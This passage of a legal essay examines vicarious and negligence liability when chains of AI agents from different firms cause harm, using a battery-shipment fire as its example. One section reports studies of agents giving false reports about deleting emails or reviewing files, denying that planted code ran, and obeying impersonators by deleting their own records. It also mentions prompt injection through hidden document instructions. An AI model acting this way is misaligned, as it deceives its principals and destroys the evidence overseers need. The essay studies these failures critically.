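In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2014), a teenager who worked at a franchised store in California sued Domino's and the store's owner, alleging that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her. Domino's had extensive rules on how to make and deliver pizzas, but the owner hired and managed the staff. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Domino's. It held that a franchisor is liable as an employer only if it has kept or assumed a general right to control matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and the workers' day-to-day behaviour. The dissenting judges would have sent the case to a jury, partly because of evidence that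 a Domino's representative had pressed the owner to dismiss the assistant manager.

A franchisor's standards can amount to control when they govern the activity that caused the harm. *Parker v. Domino's Pizza* (1993) concerned a crash involving a franchise's delivery driver. A Florida appeals court found that Domino's franchise contract and manual regulated the store closely enough for a jury to decide whether Domino's was liable.

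Like a franchisor, D sets rules for everyone who uses its model, trains the model to follow them and can cut off a customer who breaks them. But R decides which goods to ship, which tools to provide and when a person must approve a booking. Under *Patterson*, D would probably not be R's employer, because it has no general right to run R's returns business.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because D influences the manner of the work more closely than a franchisor does. A franchise owner can ignore the manual, and the staff will follow the owner, but D's training directly affects the model every time R uses it. A court that followed *Parker* might give this difference a lot of weight.

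But the training is general, and D left it to R to decide whether its agent should check a hazard class before shipping batteries. That is a good answer if D supplies a general-purpose model, but it would be a poor one if D sold a product for shipping dangerous goods and had itself designed the checking procedure.

### Choosing and supervising the next agent

When a claim rests on a firm's own carelessness, Gabison and Xian would apply negligent selection to the choice of the first AI agent, which a person makes. Once that agent starts selecting others, they think a claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision. The law requires more supervision when the danger is greater. In their example, an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

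R's agent could ship lithium batteries, so it belongs nearer to the library. The warehouse owner could argue that R was careless to let software choose any freight company for dangerous goods without a list of approved firms. The owner would not need to prove that anyone at R made a bad choice when the sub-agent engaged F. A signed agent card would be a weak defence, since it confirms F's identity but not its competence.

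Gabison and Xian also argue that if only the orchestrator were liable, nobody would have a reason to improve the sub-agents. That problem does not arise inside R's system, because R runs both the orchestrator and the sub-agents and would have to pay for the mistakes of either. The argument is much stronger when other companies supply the sub-agents. If R always paid for the fire and could not recover the money, T would have little reason to correct its tool.

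When several companies provide the agents, Gabison and Xian expect courts either to divide the damages by each provider's contribution or to hold each provider liable for the full amount. Courts dislike dividing damages when the contributions are hard to estimate, so Gabison and Xian advise providers to agree on their shares by contract. They also suggest that courts might infer carelessness from the accident itself if a system is too opaque to explain, or impose strict liability because multi-agent systems cause harm too often. No court has to take either step, and the second would be a large change. Gabison and Xian also assume that the principal has enough control to be vicariously liable, which R would deny about F.

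### The battery shipment link by link

To apply these rules to the fire, it helps to count companies instead of programs. R's purchasing agent started a shipping sub-agent, but both are part of R's system. The sub-agent has no separate owner for the warehouse owner to sue, so R is the only possible employer. The result would be the same if R had used one agent or a tree of fifty, or if the purchasing agent's instructions to the sub-agent had omitted that the goods were batteries.

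Control at this link matters mainly for deciding whether R's own staff were careless, for instance by not requiring human approval for dangerous goods. If R had rented the shipping sub-agent from a vendor that wrote the sub-agent's instructions, the vendor would be another company in the chain and probably R's contractor.

Between R and F, only R could be the employer. F wrote its agent's instructions, chose T's tool and, if it is a typical freight business, serves many customers. R could describe the job, answer questions and try to cancel the job, but could not see or change how F's agent worked. On those facts, F is an independent contractor, and R is not liable for F's negligence unless an exception such as a nondelegable duty applies. R could still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing F.

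R's position would be weaker if F worked only for R, had to follow R's written procedure for hazardous goods and had to use the tools R selected. It would be weaker still if R's staff told F's staff how to handle this shipment. A court could then find that R had the right to control the step that went wrong, and under *Tarron* or *Viasystems* it could hold both companies liable for the same employee's negligence.

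Between F and T, F is the party that might be vicariously liable for the other's mistake. F's agent sent details of the goods and received a hazard class, but had no say in how the tool reached its answer. If T offers the same service to anyone who pays, it looks like an independent laboratory that tests samples for a fee, and F would not be vicariously liable for its mistake. F might still have been careless to rely on the answer without checking it. F would also probably answer to R for the error, because F had undertaken to arrange the whole shipment.

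The answer would change if F wrote the classification rules, could correct individual results and directed T's staff in maintaining the tool. F might then be liable to the warehouse owner for the negligence of T's staff. If F had instead bought a copy of the tool and run it on its own computers, F would be using its own software, and T would be only the developer. In any of these versions, R could not realistically be treated as T's employer unless R controlled how F used T.

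D, at the other end of the chain, supplies the model that R uses. D probably does not answer for how R ran its shipping, whether D is compared to an employer that lends out a worker or to a franchisor. R wrote the instructions for returns, chose the tools and could require a check before the booking. D can update the model or suspend R's account, but these powers do not give it a general right to direct R's shipments.

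A different product could reverse that result. Suppose D sold R a finished returns service, wrote the instructions, employed staff to review dangerous shipments and did not let customers change the procedure. D would then be doing the job as well as supplying the software. Like F, it would be an independent business that answers for its own staff, and R would usually not be liable for their mistakes. If R's managers could also give those reviewers orders, both companies might be liable.

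### Who pays if T is insolvent?

Suppose a court finds R, F and T negligent and assigns 20% of the fault to R, 30% to F and 50% to T. D and the warehouse owner are not at fault. The damages are $400,000, and T is insolvent and uninsured.

In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, R owes $80,000 and F owes $120,000. The warehouse owner recovers $200,000 and bears the loss of T's half. Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full $400,000 from any defendant that can pay, including R, which had the smallest share of the fault.

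R could then claim contribution, which is a payment from others who are liable for the same harm. If F had to contribute only its own 30%, R would get back $120,000 and bear $280,000. Some states avoid this by reallocating an insolvent defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault. R and F would then split T's $200,000 in the ratio of 20 to 30, adding $80,000 to R's share and $120,000 to F's. In total, R would bear $160,000 and F would bear $240,000.

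| Rule | R bears | F bears | Owner recovers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Each firm pays only its share | $80,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with T's share reallocated | $160,000 | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| Each firm pays only its share, but F is vicariously liable for T | $80,000 | $320,000 | $400,000 |

Many states have rules between these extremes. In Texas, for example, a defendant is generally jointly and severally liable only if its share of the fault is more than 50%. Neither R nor F would reach that threshold, so the warehouse owner would again recover $200,000.

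The last row of the table shows why the link between F and T matters so much to the owner. If F had enough control over T's staff to be vicariously liable for them, F would have to cover T's 50% as well as its own 30%, and the owner would recover everything even without joint and several liability. Proving that R controlled F would make R liable for F's $120,000, but F can already pay that, so the owner would benefit only if F also became insolvent. The amount recoverable from R would then be $200,000 instead of $80,000.

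## Can anyone prove who was in control?

A court can divide fault among R, F and T only if somebody can show what each company's software did. After the fire, the warehouse owner has $400,000 of ruined goods and some shipping papers with R's name on them. The owner may not know that F's agent consulted a classification tool, let alone that T runs it. In an American lawsuit, the owner can demand records from the companies it sues and from others that may hold evidence, but this helps only if someone kept them.

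For each handoff, the owner needs to establish who gave which instruction and under what permission, what answer came back, and who could have stopped the work. The instruction is evidence of how closely one company directed the other, and the permission shows whether the company had allowed its agent to arrange this kind of job. A firm that relied on an obviously wrong answer was probably careless, and a firm that could have stopped the work may have missed a chance to prevent the fire.

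| Handoff | Instruction | Permission | What came back | Who could have stopped it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Purchasing agent to shipping sub-agent | The orchestrator's written message | R's tool and approval settings | The sub-agent's final report | R's staff, if the settings made the software wait for them |
| Shipping sub-agent to F's agent | The task as R's software sent it | R's account or credential | Status updates and a booking | R by cancelling, F by rejecting the task |
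| F's agent to T's tool | Details of the goods | F's account with T | The hazard class | F by checking the class, T by refusing an incomplete request |

R controls all the evidence in the first row, and its software may save much of it automatically. R and F each have one side of their exchange, but R cannot see what passed between F and T.

### What companies record

Srinivasan regards the lack of records between companies as the central problem of multi-agent liability. Without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a claimant has almost no way to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. She points to repeated failures in automated trading, decentralised finance and networks of connected devices, which have shown that investigators can reconstruct events only if the system kept records from the start.

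In June 2026 she proposed three remedies. Regulators would require a log at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. A common identity standard would tie each agent to its developer. Legislators would decide how developers share liability when their agents combine without a human choosing the combination. They could adopt joint and several liability, proportional shares, or a presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

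The logging proposal is sensible, but the developer is often the wrong company to identify. A log that listed only D, the model's developer, would omit R, the company with the most control over the shipment. The proposed presumption could also pick the wrong company. It applies to R, which can explain its own settings, if "developer" means the company that assembled the agent, but if it means the company that trained the model, D has to defend choices it may never have seen.

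Many companies collect technical data on their agents, but Cheong and colleagues note that its purpose is debugging. Such data might show that T's tool answered F's request in a fifth of a second without an error code, but not whether the hazard class was right. Cheong and colleagues propose keeping three more records: one of which company shaped the system at each stage, a trail from training to deployment that shows when a provider's rule overrode a user's instruction, and a note of any conflict between the provider's interests and the user's goals. Without such records, an outsider usually cannot tell whether a harmful output resulted from too little testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a restriction it added to prevent something worse.

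### Can software find the agent that failed?

Even a complete log may be hard to interpret. Engineers have the same problem when a system of agents fails, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause by reading the log.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first large test, a dataset called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer real-world research questions. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They settled doubtful cases together and checked one another's work. A step was decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This resembles the legal test of but-for causation, under which a defendant's carelessness caused the harm only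 if the harm would not have happened without it. If several steps qualified, the experts chose the earliest.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading everything at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. At best, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent, while reading step by step was usually better for finding the mistake. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

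The scores were low partly because the logs recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with full records, including each agent's inputs, configuration and tool calls. With these records, their best method for reading logs identified the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they removed the inputs and system setup information, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method re-run parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33%.

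More recent results are better. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised model on labelled failures instead of using a general one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gave Who&When logs to newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Best score for the agent | Best score for the step |
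| :- | :- | :- |
| Zhang and colleagues, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, specialised model | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short runs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long runs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The rows use different sets of failures, so the table shows only a rough trend. The samples in the last two rows were also small, and the 39.3% appears to be 11 runs out of 28. All the long runs in Who&When came from a single system with a few agents. Its web-browsing agent made the decisive error more often than any other agent, so a model that tends to pick that agent can score well.

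Zheng and colleagues also found signs that accuracy could rise further without larger models. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models. For one model, a classifier found the failing step in 48% of short runs, while prompting the model directly found it in only 14%, even with the best of three prompting methods.

High accuracy can also result from how the test is built. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step is right 96% of the time on one set of failures in retail tasks. An expert witness who relied on such a score would have to show that the method does better than this guess.

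### One failure, several culprits

These tests treat each failure as having one correct answer, but the three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own cases.

The answer also depends on the rule for choosing among several mistakes. Suppose F's agent was supposed to check the hazard class against the battery maker's data sheet and did not. If engaging F was not itself a mistake, T's tool is to blame under the Who&When rule, because it made the earliest decisive error. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the decisive failure is the missed check, so F's agent is to blame on the same log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that both kinds of answer can be valid and that researchers should ask for a set of plausible causes. Tort law already works this way, since a court can find both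 T and F at fault and give each a share.

A complete log does not settle such disputes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation", for example when an investigator blames the agent that exposed a defect instead of the one that introduced it.

### Replaying the run

Changing one action and seeing whether the result changes is a more direct way to test an explanation. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. They selected 62 runs that failed consistently and asked 13 models to choose one step in each run and supply a better action. The software restored the exact state before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent finish the job five times.

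Because an agent might succeed on a second try by luck, the researchers also restarted each run with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate. Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. There were five failures that no model could repair.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what a court means by causation. If the batteries ship safely whenever the tool returns the right class and burn whenever it returns the wrong one, the owner has strong evidence that T's error mattered. But Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can work without correcting the original cause. For example, requiring R's manager to approve the booking might also have prevented the fire, but that would not show that R made the first mistake.

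Replay also requires restoring the whole system to its earlier state. The simulated retailer was built for this, but F may have changed its agent's instructions since the fire, and T may have corrected its tool. A court could order the companies to preserve old versions, but only after someone had asked for such an order.

### What the scores mean for a court

A claimant in a civil case usually has to prove that a fact is more likely true than not. An 82% score for naming the agent doesn't show that a model would meet that standard in a given case, because the score is an average over runs in which the researchers already knew that one agent in one system was to blame. A model might be far less reliable on a log with three owners, one of whom has withheld its part. American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether a jury should hear an expert who used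 it, and they should ask for the error rate on cases like the one before them.

The owner has an easier task than the engineers in these studies, who need to know which agent to repair, because the owner only has to identify the company. The important boundaries are between R, F and T, where the records are also weakest. Finding the exact step matters mainly for proving that a company was careless, because it shows which check was missing.

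The automated methods may be more useful for finding patterns, since Zhang and colleagues found them better at identifying which agent fails most often across many runs than at explaining a single failure. If an analysis of R's past shipments had shown repeated errors with dangerous goods, the owner could argue that R should have added an approval step before the fire.

### When an agent's own account is wrong

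Reading an agent's final report is much easier than analysing a log, but several studies show why a court should not rely on it.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The earlier example of an agent that reset its email system to delete a single message comes from this study. A researcher who did not own the agent had asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

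Other agents obeyed people with no authority over them. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine of them, after he claimed to be in a hurry. In another case, a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent noticed the trick in a channel where it had already dealt with him, because his user ID had not changed. But in a new private channel, it accepted him as the owner. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, settings and records of past interactions, and gave him administrative access.

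This last case is especially worrying for anyone who needs evidence, because the person who misused the agent also got it to erase its records. An agent should not be able to edit the log that others use to judge its conduct.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, so their cases do not show how often agents behave this way. Two later studies measured frequency in narrower settings. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents told to review a set of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

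*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents with a planted file that ran in place of genuine software. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agents denied that the code had run. For one of those three, an independent log had recorded the code running 19 times.

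If F's agent sent R's sub-agent a message that it had checked the hazard class, the message would therefore be poor evidence that F had done so. It would still be good evidence of what R's software received, which matters if R argues that it reasonably relied on F. To prove what F's agent did, the owner would need a log that the surrounding software recorded independently of the agent. Chen and colleagues collected their data this way, using a program that copied every request and response as it passed.

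### Credentials for AI agents

A log is also of little use if nobody can tell whose agent sent a message. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a solution based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. If R adopted it, the process would work as follows:

1. R's logistics manager signs in to an identity provider, which issues a digital token confirming who the manager is.
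2. The manager registers the purchasing agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own token, which can describe its abilities and limits.
3. The manager signs a third token that authorises the agent to act. This delegation token refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it. It can also include an address for logging the agent's actions.
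4. When the agent contacts F, F's software checks the signatures and the limits before it accepts the job.

The limits are the hardest part to write. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to enforce on its own. They would have a language model translate an instruction such as "book freight, but no dangerous goods" into formal rules for the manager to check. The rules would mainly restrict which accounts, files and services the agent can reach, since software can enforce these limits even if someone tricks the agent. The system could ask a person about borderline requests, although people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading them.

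These tokens cover one step, from a person to an agent. A chain would also need the rule Blycha and colleagues propose, that no agent can pass on wider permissions than its own. R's manager might let the purchasing agent spend $5,000 a day on freight, and that agent might let its shipping sub-agent spend $300 on a single parcel. F could then see both the sub-agent's limit and the person at R whose authority it came from. A 2020 extension to OAuth 2.0 already allows a token to list the earlier parties in a chain, but a service must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access.

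Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, with identity and authentication among its priorities. According to Srinivasan, a NIST concept paper explains how existing identity standards could be adapted to systems with many agents. A separate project, OpenTelemetry, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls. Srinivasan thinks much of the necessary technology is being developed, and what is missing is a law requiring companies to use it.

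### Permission is not control

A signed credential would prove that R allowed its agent to book freight, but not that R controlled how F handled the booking. A freight consultant with a signed letter from R has authority to deal with carriers, but is still an independent contractor if R has no say in how the work is done. An unbroken chain of credentials from R to T would therefore not show whether the control test is met.

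A credential could even point to the wrong party. If an outsider hides instructions in a document and R's agent follows them, every message the agent then sends will carry R's genuine signature. The signature shows whose agent sent the message, but not that a stranger chose the action or that D's training left the model easy to deceive.

The best evidence of control is in more ordinary records, including the contract between R and F, dated copies of each agent's standing instructions, the version of the model in use, and a list of who could change the settings. Approval records are particularly useful. If R's manager approved the battery shipment two seconds after the request appeared, the owner can argue that nobody read the paperwork. Most of this evidence exists before the agent starts work, so a missing log of the run is a bigger obstacle to proving what went wrong than to proving who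 had the right to direct the work.

Credentials can still help prove fault. South and colleagues describe a doctor's AI agent that can read text but not watch video. A medical portal gives the agent a patient's full record, including a video assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use everything. If the agent's credential had stated this limit, the portal could have asked for a human review. Similarly, if R's credential excluded dangerous goods and F's agent accepted the batteries anyway, F could hardly claim that it had no warning.

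### Who should suffer for a missing log?

If a company destroys evidence, a court may let the jury infer that the evidence would have hurt that company's case, which is called an adverse inference. For electronic records, US federal courts generally require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The duty to preserve records begins only when the company should expect a lawsuit. Some state courts are less strict.

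The warehouse owner would have a strong argument if R deliberately deleted its transcripts the day after the fire. The argument would be weaker if R's software erased every transcript after 30 days and R carelessly forgot to turn this off. If F never recorded what its agent sent to T, there was nothing to destroy and the usual inference would not apply, so the rule is least effective against the companies that keep the fewest records.

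Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendants control the relevant evidence. A well-known American precedent is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious could be called on to explain what they had done. The warehouse owner is in a similar position, except that R, F and T had not taken the owner into their care as the doctors and nurses had taken the patient.

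A fair version of the rule would shift the burden only for exchanges a company could have recorded. If F could not produce its request to T, the court would presume that F had described the goods carelessly, and F could rebut this with T's copy. R could not have recorded that exchange, so the missing record should not count against R. The court also should not presume from the missing record that R controlled F, since the contract and the companies' dealings are better evidence of control. A law requiring logs at each handoff would make the presumption of carelessness easier to justify, because a company without a log would have broken a duty.

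### Privacy and cost

The strongest objection to fuller logs is privacy. Chen and colleagues found that an agent's inputs are among the most useful parts of the record, but those inputs are also likely to contain personal information. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, then disclosed it along with a bank account number when asked for the whole email. A log of everything the agent had read would have contained the same details and exposed them all to anyone who broke into it. F may also want to protect its agent's instructions as a trade secret.

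South and colleagues also warn that if every agent has to check in with one central identity provider, that provider can follow a person's activity across many services. They describe an alternative in which the agent carries signed credentials and reveals only the facts each service needs, though running it on a large scale would take companies more work.

Cost seems a weaker objection, at least for risky work. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis used had 66 steps on average, and the written record of each was about 14,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Storing this costs very little. Expert review is more expensive, but the three people who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, less than half an hour each. Long chains would take more time, and lawyers' experts charge more than researchers do, but the review would still cost little compared with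 a $400,000 fire. The expense would be harder to justify for low-risk work, such as booking restaurant tables.

Companies could reduce both problems by keeping full records only for dangerous or expensive tasks, and by leaving the contents with the company that created them. At each handoff, R and F could exchange a cryptographic fingerprint of the message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A court could then order F to produce the original and check it against R's copy of the code. This check would detect a later alteration, but not an exchange with T that F had never recorded.

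## Does tying liability to control reward firms for giving it up?

When a firm keeps full logs, writes detailed instructions and makes a manager approve risky steps, it produces most of the evidence that it controlled the work. If that evidence makes the firm liable for mistakes it would not otherwise have to pay for, its lawyers may advise it to cut back on these safeguards.

### What the firm compares

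Suppose a firm gives a batch of tasks to AI agents. Without supervision, the expected harm to strangers (each possible loss weighted by its probability) is 100. Supervision costs 20 and cuts the expected harm to 40. The total cost is therefore 100 without supervision and 60 with it, so the firm ought to supervise.

Whether tying liability to control rewards firms for giving up control depends on the liability rule. If a firm is liable only when it supervises, it pays 60 if it supervises and nothing if it stands back.

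| Rule | Firm pays if it supervises | Firm pays if it stands back | Firm's choice | Total cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Liable only if it supervises | 60 | 0 | Stands back | 100 |
| Never liable | 20 | 0 | Stands back | 100 |
| Liable either way | 60 | 100 | Supervises | 60 |

The result doesn't depend much on the figures. Under the first rule, the firm would choose not to supervise even if supervision were free and cut the harm to 1. The rule can also be worse than no liability. Suppose supervision saves the firm 30 by preventing damage to its own stock. A firm that is never liable to strangers would spend 20 to save 30, but a firm that becomes liable by supervising would pay 60 to save 30, so it wouldn't supervise.

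Not supervising is sometimes the right choice. Gabison and Xian point out that human oversight is expensive in many AI applications, and if it cost 70 here, supervising would raise the total cost to 110. A firm that is liable whether or not it supervises has a reason to choose well, because it bears the costs of both supervision and harm.

### When the contractor cannot pay

The example assumes that no one else pays when the firm gives up control, but with human contractors, someone often does. If F has to compensate victims, it will add the expected cost to its fee, so R will pay for the risk indirectly. An F that took no care but could pay every claim would charge an extra 100, and R would do better to supervise. If F could pay only a tenth of the claims, it would charge an extra 10, and R would compare 60 with 10. R would supervise only if F could pay more than 60% of the harm.

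Workers' ability to pay is central to the economic case for vicarious liability in Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). If every worker could pay and bargaining cost nothing, it would hardly matter whether the law put liability on the worker or the firm, because they could shift it by contract. Sykes finds that many of the ten Restatement factors are indirect signs of whether a hirer can observe and influence a worker's precautions. But the list omits insolvency, and its first factor is how much control the agreement gives the hirer. Sykes objects that this factor lets a firm avoid liability by agreeing not to control the worker.

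*Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.* (1965) shows how this can happen. A service station operator poured petrol into a hot carburettor, the can caught fire, and the operator threw it onto the plaintiff, who was badly burned. A federal appeals court held that the operator was an independent contractor, who controlled repairs, opening hours and hiring. Cities Service owned the land, building and main equipment. The operator was the station's eleventh in less than seven years, had no assets and little if any insurance, and filed for bankruptcy about eight months after the accident. When business was poor, the company had cut the rent to a dollar a month and guaranteed the operator's earnings. Sykes argues that the arrangement kept open a station that probably could not have covered the cost of its own accidents.

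Sykes would not hold every supplier liable. If a customer slips in a rural grocery that also sells petrol, the oil company should be no more liable than the bakery that supplies the bread. The same reasoning would protect D, which supplies a general model to thousands of businesses and cannot easily check how each one ships its goods.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why a contractor with few assets takes too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. In Shavell's model, efficient care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that care, and *L* is the loss. A strictly liable, risk-neutral party with assets *y* smaller than *L* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so it takes less care than is efficient, and none at all if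 *y* is low enough.

Suppose F can check a hazard class for $1, and the check reduces the chance of a $400,000 fire from three in 100,000 to two in 100,000. The check prevents $4 of expected harm, so F should make it. But if F has only $40,000, the check saves F just 40 cents.

Arlen and Macleod (2005), in *Beyond master-servant*, argue that basing liability on the line between employees and contractors discourages firms from controlling workers, even when control is the best way to prevent accidents, and encourages them to hire contractors who cannot pay damages. They add that firms neglect other ways to make contractors careful because the firms do not bear the full cost of accidents.

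There is some evidence that firms give up control to avoid liability, though it comes from pollution and workplace hazards. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether firms moved dangerous tasks into separate companies to avoid damages, using data on small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They link changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared state laws that made polluters strictly liable. These laws reduced the number and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Liability therefore seems to improve care on the whole, though some of the danger may move to firms that can't pay for the damage.

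### Agents with nothing to lose

An AI agent is the extreme case because it owns nothing. If a court treated R's own sub-agent like an independent contractor and excused R because it left the method to the sub-agent, there would be no contractor who could pay damages or charge R for the risk. Yao might make a developer such as D pay instead, but D doesn't know which of R's returned parcels contain batteries. If R is the only company that can check cheaply, making D pay gives R no reason to check.

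One of the main economic arguments against vicarious liability also doesn't apply to software. A worker may become less careful if the employer pays for accidents, and Sykes accepts that this can make vicarious liability inefficient when the employer cannot observe the worker. A program has no savings at risk, so R's liability cannot make it less careful. The case for holding R liable is therefore stronger for its own software agents than for its employees. This reasoning does not extend to F, whose owners might take less care if they expected R to pay.

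The problem further along the chain is that someone with very little money could rent a model, publish an agent card and start accepting freight jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that the people behind AI agents may be unable to pay, outside the court's jurisdiction or hard to find.

R's agent may choose such an operator even if R does not intend to evade liability. In the example, a careful operator that can pay its claims has to recover 60 per batch, 20 for care and 40 for harm. An operator that takes no care and can pay only a tenth of its claims has to recover 10. An agent told to find the cheapest freight company will tend to pick the second operator, thousands of times a year, without anyone at R considering the risk.

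### Can a firm give up the right to control?

One reply to the incentive argument is that liability depends on the right to control, so a firm can't avoid it by leaving that right unused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a deployer probably has control if it can configure, constrain and terminate an agent. R can do all three with its own agents. If a court treated those powers as enough for liability, R would be liable whether or not it used them, and would therefore have a reason to supervise.

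This is a good reply within R's own system, provided that the law makes firms liable for their software's errors and courts reject the view that someone who sets only the goal counts as hiring a contractor.

It is much weaker when R uses somebody else's agent. R can rent a finished product that doesn't let customers change the instructions, or allow its sub-agent to send the job to F. In both cases R really lacks the right to direct the work. R's lawyers could then prefer a product with fewer settings, even if it were less safe. With a handoff at run time, R doesn't even have to negotiate away the right, since the A2A protocol hides F's tools and plan from the start.

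### Does negligence law fill the gap?

R may still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. If a court decides that reasonable care includes the supervision in the example, a firm that doesn't supervise faces liability of 100, while one that does spends 20 and owes nothing more. Negligence law would then be enough to make the firm supervise.

Shavell finds that negligence also works better than strict liability against parties with limited assets, because taking proper care removes their liability altogether. If the law requires F to check the hazard class, F can spend $1 on the check, or skip it and face a three in 100,000 chance of losing its $40,000. Skipping has an expected cost of $1.20, so F will make the check. If F had only $20,000 to lose, the expected cost would be 60 cents, and it would skip the check.

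The weakness of negligence is that victims have to prove it. Suppose they can prove a failure to supervise only half the time. Not supervising then costs the firm 50 on average, which is still more than the 20 it would spend on supervision. But if supervising also makes the firm vicariously liable for the remaining harm, supervision costs it 60 in total, so it chooses not to supervise. Adding vicarious liability for control therefore raises the success rate victims need to exceed for the firm to supervise from 20% to 60%.

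That success rate is harder to reach when an AI agent hands off work during a run, because the warehouse owner would have to show what a reasonable firm would have done about an operator that no person chose. Negligence is easier to prove in a decision that R's staff made in advance, so negligence law is better at making R set sensible limits before a run than at making it watch each handoff.

### Customers and insurers

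Customers may demand supervision even if the law does not require it. Sykes explains that if customers knew how careful and solvent every firm was, they would pay less to risky firms, and the choice of liability rule would matter little. A large manufacturer could refuse to deal with R unless a person approved every shipment of dangerous goods. But most customers have neither the information nor the bargaining power to make such demands, and R's shoppers mainly want their refunds. The warehouse owner is not R's customer, so cannot withhold payment to press for supervision.

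Insurers have a stronger reason to care about harm to strangers, since they pay the claims. But Shavell shows that the companies most in need of insurance have the least reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

A law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they cannot. AI agents may be easier for insurers to observe than many human workers are. An insurer could read R's permission settings, require approval for batteries and check the logs for compliance. It would have more trouble pricing a chain whose members change with every job, unless R agreed to use only operators on an approved list.

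*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents carry liability insurance or post cryptocurrency as security. It recommends starting with liability for the person or company behind the agent, then gradually moving to insurance and deposits. Holding that person or company liable encourages tight control, which the paper treats as a drawback because it limits what agents can do. But when an agent ships batteries, tight control is a major reason to impose liability. Security deposits also have a problem that Shavell identified in minimum asset rules. A deposit large enough to cover a rare $400,000 fire would exclude operators who could easily afford the expected cost of their accidents.

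### Courts that look at power over outsiders

Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, disputes the common belief that American firms can reliably escape liability by outsourcing. Van Loo argues that courts deciding who controlled an outside business look for the power to monitor, instruct and punish it, and that technology has increased all three.

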